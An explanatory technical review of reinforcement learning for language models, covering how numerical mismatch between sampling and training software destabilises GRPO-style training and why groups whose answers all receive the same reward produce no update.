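A computer stores each number with limited precision and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a four-bit format that has no value between 2 and 3. In that format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 = 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) = 2, because 2.5 rounds to 2. Training normally uses 16-bit numbers, which have much smaller rounding errors, but a large model performs billions of additions for each token.

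The two programs add in different orders because the sampler works token by token on a batch that keeps changing in size, while the trainer works on whole answers. Each splits its sums across GPUs in the way fastest for its own work. They may also use different *kernels*, the small GPU routines that carry out each operation. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the mismatch to the splitting. Using the same kernels slows the programs only a little, but forcing both to add in the same order can slow them a lot.

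The mismatch is larger in mixture-of-experts models, because a rounding error can change which expert the router picks when two are nearly tied. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled answers to 2,048 maths problems from Qwen3-30B-A3B, then ran the same answers through the training software. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. These differences exist before any update, whereas GSPO's designers were concerned with routing changes between updates. The KL divergence between the two programs was about 0.0015 per token, compared with 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, a *dense* model, which has no experts to choose between.

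### How rounding errors make training off-policy

If the probabilities differ, the answers come from a slightly different policy than the one the trainer is updating, so training that looks on-policy is off-policy from the first update. The differences build up over an answer. At 0.0015 per token, a 5,000-token answer is typically about 2,000 times less probable under the training software than under the sampling software. At the dense model's rate, the factor is about 25.

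The errors don't fully cancel, because the sampler more often picks tokens whose probability it overestimates. Zhu and colleagues found that this bias made up only 7–10% of the average mismatch during normal training, but 51% when a run began to collapse. They also found that, for tokens of equal entropy, the typical mismatch was 65–96% as large as the typical change in a token's log-probability from one update. An error of that size matters because the importance ratio is supposed to measure how far the policy has moved.

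Marek and Ryabinin explain how such errors can compound. At any point in an answer, the expected update is

E[A · s] = E[A] · E[s] + Cov(A, s)

where A is the advantage, s is the gradient of the next token's log-probability in the training software, and the averages are over tokens drawn by the sampler. The covariance holds the useful information about which tokens led to better rewards. The other term, which they call *drift*, depends on the advantages only through their average. If the two programs agree, E[s] is zero, for the same reason that a baseline cancels out. If they disagree, E[s] pulls the trainer's probabilities toward the sampler's when the average advantage is positive and pushes them away when it is negative.

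Suppose the trainer gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, but the sampler gives them 0.6 and 0.4. If every answer has an advantage of +1, there is nothing to learn, yet the expected gradient on the first token's score is 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1. With a fixed sampler, this gradient would fall to zero once the trainer also gave the first token 0.6. In reinforcement learning, however, the sampler receives the trainer's new weights. If it again gives the first token a higher probability than the trainer does, the gradient stays positive and the trainer's probability for that token keeps rising.

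Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, shrinks the drift but doesn't remove it. The advantages in a group sum to zero over whole answers, but partway through an answer the expected advantage is positive after a promising start and negative after a mistake. When Marek and Ryabinin deliberately altered the sampler's weights, training was most stable with group-centred rewards and least stable when all rewards were zero or positive, as their account predicts.

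### VeXact: removing the mismatch and nothing else

A mismatch that grows as a run fails could be a symptom of some other problem. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests whether the mismatch is the cause by using VeXact, sampling software whose token probabilities match the training software's bit for bit. VeXact uses the same model code and kernels as the training software and adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

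The first experiments used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, with one update per batch and without clipping, which might have hidden the effect. In each comparison, one run sampled with vLLM, a widely used program, and the other with VeXact. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the vLLM run improved at first but began to degrade after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534. On the dense Qwen3-1.7B, the VeXact run was also much more stable.

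Only the sampling software changed, so this is stronger causal evidence than most explanations of collapse have. The REINFORCE runs used a single random seed, but Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern with a separate system, UniMatch. Over 300 steps on the base version of the same 30-billion-parameter model, their ordinary run's score on AIME 2024 fell from 34.3% to 2.2%, while the matched run improved throughout.

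GRPO adds a complication, because its importance ratio needs each token's probability under the old policy, and there are two ways to get it. With *recomputation*, the training software calculates that probability again. With *bypass*, it uses the value that the sampler recorded. The VeXact experiments tried both on Qwen3-1.7B, with groups of eight answers:

| Run | Training reward |
|---|---|
| VeXact | Stayed around 0.93 |
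| vLLM, recomputation | Fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, then fell to nearly zero after step 1,665 |
| vLLM, bypass | Fell to about 0.4 but not to zero |

These runs used seed 42. VeXact also stayed stable with seeds 43 and 44, and it did better in comparisons on Llama 3.2 and a second maths dataset.

In the recomputation failure, the average KL divergence between the current and old policies, a common monitoring measure, stayed nearly flat for about 700 steps while the reward was already falling. If both probabilities come from the training software, the comparison doesn't include the mismatch, and errors in opposite directions can also cancel in the average. Separating tokens by the sign of their advantage showed that recomputation distorted the contributions of tokens with negative advantages more than those of tokens with positive ones. It therefore biased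 the update as well as adding noise.

The mismatch itself is a better warning sign. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that it grew before the collapse in every algorithm that failed.

Bypass uses the correct sampling probability, but the trainer still calculates gradients from its own, slightly different probabilities. In a small test on school maths problems, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction for their advantages during the first 10 steps. With VeXact, none did. This is surprising because all tokens share the same weights, so an update for one token can move another's probability the wrong way even when the two programs compute identical probabilities.

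### Making the two programs agree

Qi and colleagues propose switching the number format from BF16 to FP16. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, covers a very wide range of sizes but has low precision. The next number it can represent after 1 is 1.0078. FP16 covers a narrower range, but its next number after 1 is 1.00098. Using FP16 in both programs made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

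The experiment used 1,460 maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should get close to 100% training accuracy on such problems. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another, then got worse. In FP16, accuracy reached 99%, and the choice of algorithm made almost no difference. Training in BF16 was also stable when the sampler used 32-bit numbers, which suggests that the instability came from the numerical mismatch between sampling and training rather than from BF16 training itself. However, 32-bit sampling was nearly three times slower.

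Other teams got less from FP16. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that training collapsed in FP16 much as it had in BF16. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), FP16 scored at most 0.3 percentage points higher than no correction on three mixture-of-experts models. Qi and colleagues saw a clear benefit on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is also a mixture-of-experts model, so the type of model alone doesn't explain the disagreement. They also acknowledge that values in very large models might exceed FP16's range.

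Ma and colleagues instead use Rollout Routing Replay (R3), a variant of Routing Replay in which the trainer reuses the sampler's choice of experts. The trainer still calculates how much weight to give each chosen expert, so the router can keep learning. R3 halved the KL divergence between the trainer and the sampler, bringing it close to the dense model's. With one update per batch, GRPO on an instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B collapsed at step 60. With R3, it completed all 180 steps, and its best average over four maths tests rose from 62.2% to 71.8%. On a software engineering task, GRPO collapsed at about step 90 and scored 31.8% on SWE-bench Verified, while the R3 run stayed stable and scored 38.6%. Replay slowed training by only about 3%.

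Ma and colleagues already discarded prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong in their maths runs, and Zhang and colleagues did the same in their own runs, so that filter alone was not enough to prevent collapse. Zheng and colleagues also warn that replay may introduce its own bias, and say it is hard to tell whether its advantages outweigh its disadvantages.

R3 leaves the other numerical differences in place. Methods that remove all of them have been slow, reducing training throughput by up to 91% according to Zhu and colleagues. UniMatch largely avoids this slowdown, and its steps took between 0.98 and 1.04 times as long as those of the unmodified software. Where possible, each GPU computes complete results, so there are no partial sums to add. Elsewhere, UniMatch converts partial results to integers before adding them, because integer addition gives the same total in any order.

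### Correcting the update instead

A less demanding approach is to leave the mismatch in place and reweight the update. *Truncated importance sampling* multiplies each token's gradient by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's, with this ratio capped, often at 2. The cap limits the influence of a few tokens that could otherwise dominate a batch because the two programs give them very different probabilities, but it leaves some of the bias.

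The method is especially useful when engineers deliberately make the sampler less precise to save time. Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FP8-RL*, used 8-bit sampling, which was 10–20% faster on a dense model and 30–50% faster on a mixture-of-experts model. Tests of truncation have had mixed results:

| Experiment | Without truncation | With truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, instruction-tuned 30B model | Collapsed at step 60 | Collapsed at step 105 |
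| Ma and colleagues, base 30B model | Collapsed at step 105 | No collapse in 180 steps |
| Qi and colleagues, 1.5B model in BF16 | Peaked at 73% and 84%, then degraded | Peaked at 82% and 88%, then collapsed |
| Zhu and colleagues, base 30B model | Collapsed within 300 steps | Collapsed within 300 steps |
| Zhang and colleagues, base 4B model | Collapsed at about step 300 | No collapse |
| Qiu and colleagues, base 8B model with 8-bit sampling | Lost accuracy | Closely matched 16-bit sampling |

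Truncation often delays collapse, sometimes long enough for the run to finish. Whether it works depends heavily on the rest of the recipe, since truncation kept the base 30B model stable in one study but not in another.

Another remedy drops the whole answer if the training and sampling software assign it probabilities that differ too much. In Qi and colleagues' tests, this was the only correction that kept BF16 training from collapsing, but learning was slow because the ratio of the two probabilities is very noisy for a whole answer. Its best training accuracy was 95%, compared with 99% for FP16, and its AIME 2024 score was 34%, compared with 39%. Qi and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to a *deployment gap*. The correction improves the policy as the training software computes it, but users run the model in the sampling software.

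In the VeXact paper's comparison on Qwen3-1.7B, combining both corrections, truncating token weights and rejecting the worst answers, gave a reward curve close to that of the exactly matched run. Rejection worked better when it was based only on the mismatch between the programs at the same model weights than when it also counted how far the policy had moved since sampling. However, rejection can discard useful information, and the thresholds are hard to set without a matched run for comparison.

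#### Calibrated importance sampling

Yu and colleagues argue that a fixed cap affects the wrong tokens. They write the ratio as

k = p + (1 − p) · exp(ε)

where p is the trainer's probability for the token and ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds. The spread of ε was nearly the same for likely and unlikely tokens. But the factor 1 − p means that the same ε moves the ratio much further for an unlikely token, so a fixed cap mostly cuts the weights of unlikely tokens.

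Their method, *calibrated importance sampling* (CIS), limits ε instead, which caps the ratio at 1 + 2.3 · (1 − p) for a token with probability p. The cap is 3.07 when p is 0.1 and 1.23 when p is 0.9. On Qwen1.5-MoE, CIS averaged 34.8% over five maths tests, compared with 31.4% for ordinary truncation and 31.0% with no correction. It had the highest average on all three models, with three seeds each. Its lead over the next-best method was at most 0.7 points, so the ranking at the top is uncertain.

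An ablation gives better support for the idea behind CIS. A fixed cap of 1.13 truncated a similar share of tokens but reduced the average score to 8.9%, below the untrained model's 28.9%, so the choice of which tokens to truncate clearly matters. All the training used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so the results are weak evidence about long answers, where mismatch can build up most.

#### Score centering

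Marek and Ryabinin remove the drift with *score centering*, which calculates the average gradient for each token under the sampler's probabilities and subtracts it from the update. Storing the probabilities of the whole vocabulary would take about 20 terabytes for a large batch, so they store only those of the 128 most likely tokens and approximate the rest. With this approximation, score centering slowed their runs by less than 1%.

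Marek and Ryabinin tested score centering on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with increasingly coarse numerical precision in the sampler. With an 8-bit floating-point sampler, training was stable even without a correction and reached 58% training accuracy. When the sampler also stored its intermediate results in four bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and truncation 51%. With a cruder 8-bit integer sampler and four-bit intermediate results, score centering reached 30%, truncation 12%, and every other method less than 5%. They deliberately made the mismatch severe to simulate a longer run with a milder mismatch. Under mild mismatch, score centering did no better than the alternatives.

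Score centering also does less well when the sampler has old weights. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-0.6B on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps. With an 8-bit sampler, score centering gave 46.5% accuracy, the same as on-policy training. When the sampler kept its initial weights throughout, accuracy was 12.2%, and adding truncated importance weights raised it to 32.0%. Centering still measures the covariance on the sampler's choices, which no longer represent the trainer's well once the trainer has changed a lot.

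### Is the learning rate the real problem?

Zhang and colleagues argue that rounding alone does not explain the mismatch. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and one update per batch. The mismatch and the gradient norm grew together, and the run collapsed at about step 300. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the mismatch stayed small. Both runs used the same software and number format, so the size of the updates must have affected the mismatch. They suspect that large, noisy updates move the weights into regions where small errors have larger effects, but they leave this as an open question.

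A smaller learning rate helps because it reduces the harm from noise more than it reduces progress. In their analysis, an update's expected improvement is roughly proportional to the learning rate, and the noise penalty is proportional to the square of the learning rate. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore cuts progress to about a tenth and the noise penalty to a hundredth.

Training entirely at the lower rate would be slow, so they start high and use answer length to decide when to lower the rate. Early in their runs, the average answer suddenly grew from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000 or 4,000. They prove that the gradient error caused by the mismatch is at most proportional to the square of the answer's length, so tripling the length raises that limit ninefold. They multiply the number of steps before the surge in length by 1.8, then halve the learning rate each time that many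 steps pass, until it reaches a tenth of its starting value.

On the four-billion-parameter model, halving the learning rate every 125 or 204 steps prevented collapse, while halving it every 250 steps only delayed it. On an eight-billion-parameter model, halving it every 160 steps worked best. The schedule also stabilised the FP16 run and improved accuracy when added to truncation. The factor of 1.8 comes from these two models, so it may not suit other models.

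These results fit the VeXact experiment better than the paper's title suggests. VeXact removed the mismatch, and training was stable without a special learning-rate schedule. Zhang and colleagues kept the mismatched software but stabilized training by making the updates smaller. Collapse may therefore require both a mismatch and updates large enough to amplify it, which would explain why fixing either one can work.

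The accounts conflict over whether the numerical mismatch grows. Li and colleagues split the total gap into a *numerical discrepancy*, which exists between the programs even at the same weights, and a *policy lag*, which appears when the trainer has updated its weights and the sampler still uses the old ones. In their runs, the discrepancy stayed roughly constant and only the lag grew. Zhang and colleagues made a single update on each fresh batch, so their runs had no lag, but the mismatch grew anyway. In one of Ma and colleagues' collapsing runs, also with one update per batch, the programs eventually gave more than 10% of tokens probabilities that differed by over a factor of two. The 40-step runs probably ended too early to show this growth.

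The size of the initial mismatch also doesn't predict collapse very well. Marek and Ryabinin's uncorrected run with an 8-bit sampler was stable for 800 steps, but the VeXact paper's ordinary vLLM run on a closely related model began to fail after 280 steps. Marek and Ryabinin used shorter answers, and other settings also differed. Training one model at several learning rates and answer lengths, with and without exact matching, would separate these effects.

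## Why does a prompt teach nothing when all its answers get the same reward?

GRPO gets no update from a prompt whose answers all earn the same reward, because it compares each reward with the group's average. If all eight answers in a group are correct, each reward is 1, the average is 1, and every difference is zero. The differences are also zero if all eight are wrong and earn 0. So neither a prompt the policy has mastered nor one it can't solve changes the weights. Matching the sampler to the trainer and lowering the learning rate protect a run from harmful updates, but they don't help with these prompts.

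In such a *uniform group*, the standard deviation of the rewards is also zero, so the advantage formula gives 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard software sets the advantage to zero in this case. The group also contributes nothing to later updates on the same batch, because its importance ratios are multiplied by zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the clipped objective for a uniform group doesn't depend on the weights, so its gradient is always zero.

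### The update from a group with k correct answers

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the update for any number of correct answers. Let

sᵢ = ∇θ log πθ(yᵢ | x)

be the direction in which the weights must move to make answer i more probable. Statisticians call sᵢ a *score vector*, although it has nothing to do with the reward. In the first update after sampling, when every importance ratio is 1, and leaving out any KL term, the group contributes

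g = (1/G) Σ Aᵢ sᵢ

If rewards are 0 or 1 and k of the G answers are correct, the mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is

σ = √( (k/G)(1 − k/G) ) = √(k(G − k)) / G

Each correct answer has the advantage (1 − k/G)/σ = (G − k)/(Gσ), and each wrong answer has −k/(Gσ). Let s̄₊ be the average score vector of the correct answers and s̄₋ that of the wrong ones. The correct answers' vectors add up to k·s̄₊ and the wrong answers' to (G − k)·s̄₋, so

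g = (1/G) · [ k(G − k)/(Gσ) · s̄₊ − k(G − k)/(Gσ) · s̄₋ ] = k(G − k)/(G²σ) · (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

Because k(G − k)/G² is σ², this simplifies to

g = σ · (s̄₊ − s̄₋) = √(k(G − k))/G · (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

Bay and Yearick call this the *group-standard-deviation identity*. σ scales the difference s̄₊ − s̄₋, which points toward the correct answers and away from the wrong ones. When k = 0 or k = G, the answers are all wrong or all correct, so there is no difference to compute and the update is zero. The argument still holds when GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer, because this only replaces each score vector with its per-token average.

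The table gives the values for groups of eight.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

A nearly uniform group is therefore very different from a uniform one. A single correct answer among eight raises σ from zero to 0.33, two-thirds of its maximum, and that answer gets the largest advantage possible in a group of eight. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes the advantages as shrinking toward zero when most rollouts in a group get the same score, but this is true only of the seven matching answers. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, which makes the multiplier σ². With one correct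 answer among eight, that multiplier is 44% of its maximum.

Bay and Yearick describe σ as the length of the update, which is true in their test model, where each prompt has a single adjustable number and s̄₊ − s̄₋ always has length 1. A language model has billions of weights, and the score vectors of different answers are probably close to perpendicular, as the low starting value of Huang and colleagues' gradient index suggests. The vector of a lone correct answer is then longer than the average of four such vectors. This offsets the smaller σ, so every mixed group gives an update of roughly the same length. The useful part of the update still grows with σ. For a given prompt, an even split gives about 1.5 times as much signal as a group with one correct answer, and about the same noise.

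### How often a group is uniform

Let p be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt correctly. If it samples the answers independently, all G are correct with probability p^G and all G are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. Both can't happen at once, so the chance of a uniform group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

The formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so the row for 0.9 also applies to a prompt that the policy solves 10% of the time.

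| Success rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | almost 0 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 6% | 0.3% | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The average success rate over a dataset poorly predicts its share of uniform groups. Suppose the policy solves half the prompts 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time. The average is 0.5, and if every prompt had that success rate, 0.8% of groups would be uniform at G = 8. The true share is 43%. Because the curve p^G + (1 − p)^G is convex, any spread in difficulty raises the share above its value at the average success rate.

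*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a nine-billion-parameter model trained on school maths problems with groups of four answers. If every prompt had a 25% success rate, 32% of the groups would have been uniform. Of 800 groups logged from one run, 69% were uniform, with 55% all wrong and 14.5% all correct.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. The formula puts the share of uniform groups at 59% for G = 4, 44% for G = 8, 32% for G = 16 and 17% for G = 64. They also count 11.2% of the problems as uniform at any group size, because the model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded in all 64 on another 7.2%.

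The 44% is about right, since drawing groups of eight from the recorded attempts gives 43%. The figure for G = 64 is too high. The 64 recorded attempts at each problem form a group of that size, and only 11.2% of those groups were uniform. The formula gives too high a figure because it treats the measured success rate as exact, so it assigns a problem solved 63 times out of 64 a 37% chance of being uniform, although its recorded group was mixed. The 11.2% isn't a firm lower limit either, because a model with a true success rate of 1% on a problem would fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time.

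Training logs show similar shares. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on 37,970 competition-style problems before training. In 51.4% of the groups of eight answers, every answer got the same reward, and about two-thirds of these uniform groups were all wrong. When the same model trained on randomly chosen prompts, the share of uniform groups was 62% with 4 answers per prompt, 48% with 8, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32. Doubling the number of answers removed only about a fifth of the uniform groups, because most of them came from prompts with success rates close to 0 or 1.

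A more capable model doesn't necessarily have fewer groups whose answers all get the same reward. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of Qwen3.5 on programming problems. From the smallest model to the largest, 98%, 39%, 37% and 41% of the groups were uniform in this way. Between the smallest and largest models, the share of all-wrong groups fell from 98% to 13%, while the share of all-correct groups rose from zero to 28%. The smallest model, with two billion parameters, never solved more than 1.6% of its training problems and ended at 0%.

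### Why all-correct groups become more common

A similar shift can happen within a single run. As training raises the success rate p on many prompts, the chance that all G answers are correct, p^G, climbs steeply, so those prompts contribute to training less often. With 16 answers per prompt, this chance is 3% when p is 0.8, 19% when p is 0.9, and 85% when p is 0.99.

Uniform groups also become more common when a policy's answers lose variety. If the policy puts nearly all its probability on one answer to a prompt, p must be close to 0 or 1, depending on whether that answer is correct. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trains agents to operate phone apps, attributes some of its uniform groups to this loss of variety. The groups appeared throughout training, and their share tended to rise.

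*DAPO* also reports that the share of prompts with only correct answers kept rising during training. Bay and Yearick modeled this rise by shifting the Big-Math success rates upward over time, which explained 92% of the curve's variation. A generic curve that rises and levels off explained 98%, so their fit is weak evidence for their account. Their simulated training run drew each answer's correctness independently with probability p, as the formula assumes, so it is unsurprising that the formula predicted the share of uniform groups almost perfectly.

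The total share of all-wrong and all-correct groups doesn't always rise. In Koyluoglu's runs with eight prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, it stayed near 48% for 1,000 steps. Those runs used only about 8,000 of the 37,970 prompts, and held-out accuracy rose by only a few percentage points, so the success rates of most prompts probably changed little. Early in training, a fall in all-wrong groups can also offset the rise in all-correct ones.

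### What is lost on average

If 92% of a prompt's groups are uniform, it might seem that the prompt has only 8% of its proper influence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues show that this is wrong. Averaged over all possible groups, including the uniform ones, GRPO's update for a prompt is

E[g] = a · ∇θ p

where a always lies between 2(G − 1)/G and √(G − 1). For groups of eight, these limits are 1.75 and 2.65. At p = 0.5, a is about 1.86, and at p = 0.01 it is about 2.61. The rare correct answers to a hard prompt have such large advantages that, on average, they make up for the groups with no update.

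The average update is still small for very easy or very hard prompts, because ∇θ p is small. If the policy almost always fails, a slight change in its weights barely changes its success rate. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this before GRPO existed, in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. For any bounded reward, the size of the expected gradient for a prompt is at most proportional to the reward's standard deviation raised to the power 2/3, even if the expected reward is far from its maximum. In three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined, many prompts had low rewards that barely varied, and reinforcement learning had little effect on those prompts.

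Uniform groups also make the estimate noisy. A prompt with p = 0.01 and groups of eight needs about 100 answers, on average, to produce one mixed group. Most of its groups have no effect, but occasionally one causes a full-sized update based on a single correct answer.

When p is exactly 0 or 1, the update should be zero, because there is nothing to learn from the reward and changing the weights would only add noise. *Cord* (2026), a paper on language models that fill in masked tokens, shows that when the reward is constant, subtracting the average reward of the other answers removes that noise completely. GRPO does lose information when the policy solves a prompt sometimes, but all the answers in one group happen to get the same reward.

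### What happens to the batch

Suppose 44% of the groups in a batch of 512 are uniform, as on Big-Math with eight answers per prompt. The remaining groups, about 287 of them, are mixed and contribute updates. The software still divides by 512, so if the mixed groups have similar updates, the averaged gradient is 56% as large as it would be if all 512 groups were mixed. The policy also wrote 1,800 answers for the 225 uniform groups, and the rewards for those answers don't affect the weights.

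The noise falls too, but by less. If each mixed group's gradient is the same signal plus independent noise, then averaging n of them gives a noise-to-signal ratio proportional to 1/√n. Going from 512 mixed groups to 287 therefore multiplies the relative noise by √(512/287) ≈ 1.34, an increase of about a third. With *DAPO*'s groups of 16, about 348 groups would be mixed at Big-Math's rate, and the relative noise would rise by about a fifth.

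A group split evenly between correct and wrong answers carries more signal than a group with only one correct answer. How much the same-reward groups shrink the gradient also depends on how the software averages. According to *Ratio-Free Policy Optimization* (2026), the widely used training framework verl can divide by the number of tokens in the batch, including tokens with zero weight. If all-wrong groups tend to have longer answers, they then shrink the gradient by more than their share of the prompts.

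Uniform groups are a bigger problem when batches are small. Nie and colleagues' log has only four groups per update. If each has a 69% chance of being uniform, all four are uniform in about 23% of updates, and the model learns nothing from the reward in those steps. Their ordinary group-normalised runs improved only from 25.5% to an average of 28.4% on the GSM8K test. With eight answers per prompt, the average was 81.7%. This difference is consistent with the explanation, but larger groups also provide more answers to learn from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of uniform groups.

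### Adam restores the step size but not the information

Most of these recipes use the optimiser Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square. To get the step, it divides the first average by the square root of the second. If every gradient shrinks to 56% of its former size, the first average and the square root shrink equally, so the step stays the same.

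*Ratio-Free Policy Optimization* tested this by training a four-billion-parameter model twice on programming problems, multiplying the advantages by a different constant each time. The typical gradient norm differed by a factor of 7.6 between the runs, but their learning curves were indistinguishable. Over the last ten evaluations, the average scores were 66.4% and 65.5%.

Adam doesn't compensate perfectly for smaller gradients. It adds a small constant to the denominator, which matters if gradients become very small. The usual limit on the gradient norm is applied before Adam rescales the gradient, so it takes effect more often when gradients are large. And Adam's running average of squared gradients commonly covers about the last 1,000 steps. If the share of uniform groups rises faster than that, Adam divides the new, smaller gradients by an average that still includes the old, larger ones,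 so its updates are smaller for a while.

Even a perfect rescaling wouldn't recover the lost information. If noise makes up most of the gradient, as is common in reinforcement learning, Adam keeps the step about the same length, but the useful part of it shrinks. With 287 mixed groups instead of 512, the useful part is √(287/512), or about 75%, as large. Raising the learning rate would increase the noise along with the useful part. Razin and colleagues also point out that Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so it doesn't strengthen one prompt's contribution relative to another's.

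Removing uniform groups can also change which learning rate works best. Koyluoglu compared random prompts with a method that selects prompts it predicts will give mixed groups. The best learning rate differed between the two in four of ten batch configurations. In one, it was eight times as high for the selective method as for random prompts, and in another it was half as high. These differences don't isolate the effect of uniform groups, because the method also changed the mix of prompts and each setting had only two random seeds. But they do show that comparing the two approaches at one shared learning rate can favour either.

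### KL and entropy terms still act

A uniform group has no reward gradient, but it can still change the policy through other terms in the objective. If the objective includes a KL penalty, it still pulls the policy toward the reference model on that prompt, and an entropy bonus still spreads out the next-token probabilities. These terms gain influence relative to the reward as uniform groups become more common. In the example with 287 mixed groups, the KL gradient comes from all 512 groups, but the reward gradient comes from only 56% of them. Compared with a fully mixed batch, this is like raising the KL penalty's strength β from 0.04 to about 0.07. Adam doesn't correct the imbalance, because it rescales the sum of the two gradients.

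In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured this imbalance in agents that take several actions per task. They sorted prompts into six equal sets by reward variance and calculated the reward gradient separately from the gradient of the KL and entropy terms. The reward gradient grew with the variance, while the KL and entropy gradient was about the same size in every set. They argue that the KL and entropy terms therefore dominate training on low-variance prompts and push the model toward *template collapse*, in which it produces stock reasoning that hardly depends on the question.

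The measurements support the first part of this argument better than the second, because unequal gradients don't by themselves show that the KL and entropy terms cause stock reasoning. The paper is also inconsistent about the reward gradients of the lowest-variance prompts, which it describes as nearly zero in the text but substantial in a figure caption. Both could occur under GRPO if the answers to some of these prompts all got the same reward and the answers to others got slightly different rewards.

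*DAPO* has neither term, so a uniform group there would contribute nothing to the gradient. Training on other prompts can still make the group's prompt easier or harder, because the model uses the same weights for all prompts. A prompt that teaches nothing at one step may therefore be useful later. Koyluoglu cites a training run for search agents in which about 20% of the distinct queries changed from uniform to mixed rewards.

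### Critics and other baselines

The update is zero because the baseline is the group's own average reward. PPO uses its critic's prediction as the baseline instead. If the critic predicts a reward of 0.9 for a prompt, the advantage at the start of each answer is about +0.1 when all eight answers are correct and about −0.9 when all eight are wrong. PPO can therefore learn from answers that all get the same reward, as long as that reward differs from the prediction.

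A critic doesn't help with prompts that the policy never solves, because it learns to predict 0 for them and the advantages disappear again. Razin and colleagues prove that PPO's expected gradient also becomes small when the reward varies little, as long as the policy is still close to the one that generated the answers.

A baseline averaged over the whole batch also avoids automatic zeros. If 60% of all answers in the batch are correct, each answer in an all-correct group gets +0.4 and each answer in an all-wrong group gets −0.6, before any rescaling. Many PPO implementations similarly subtract the batch average from their advantages and divide by the batch's standard deviation, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. A batch-wide baseline applied directly to rewards ignores differences in difficulty between prompts. It keeps reinforcing answers to prompts that the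 policy always solves and suppressing answers to prompts that it never solves, which adds noise.

*C-GRPO* (2026) subtracts each group's own average reward before normalising over the batch. The differences within each group add up to zero, so their batch average is also zero, and uniform groups still get no update. Using a batch-wide scale doesn't help these groups unless the baseline also comes from outside the group.

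Nie and colleagues use a fixed baseline that gives every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1. They prove that, on average, the updates from all-wrong groups raise the chance that at least one of G answers is correct. Making the sampled wrong answers less probable frees probability for other answers, some of which are correct if p is above zero. On GSM8K, the fixed baseline averaged 73.8% with groups of four, compared with 28.4% for the group baseline. With groups of eight, the lead was much smaller, 85.8% against 81.7%. The untrained model scored 25.5%, which is low for a recent model of that size on school maths, so some of the improvement may have come from learning the expected answer format.

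With a fixed baseline, the advantages in a group no longer sum to zero. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that the nonzero sum pushes all rarely sampled tokens in the same direction. Adam gives each of these tokens a step of the same size, so the probabilities of a large part of the vocabulary can rise or fall together for reasons unrelated to the task.

### What changes with graded rewards

Some tasks have more than two possible rewards, such as the fraction of tests that a program passes. Exact ties are then less common, though they still occur when every answer passes the same number of tests. The update for a mixed group becomes

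g = Cov(r, s) / std(r)

where Cov(r, s) is the covariance, within the group, between the rewards and the score vectors. With 0/1 rewards, this reduces to the earlier identity.

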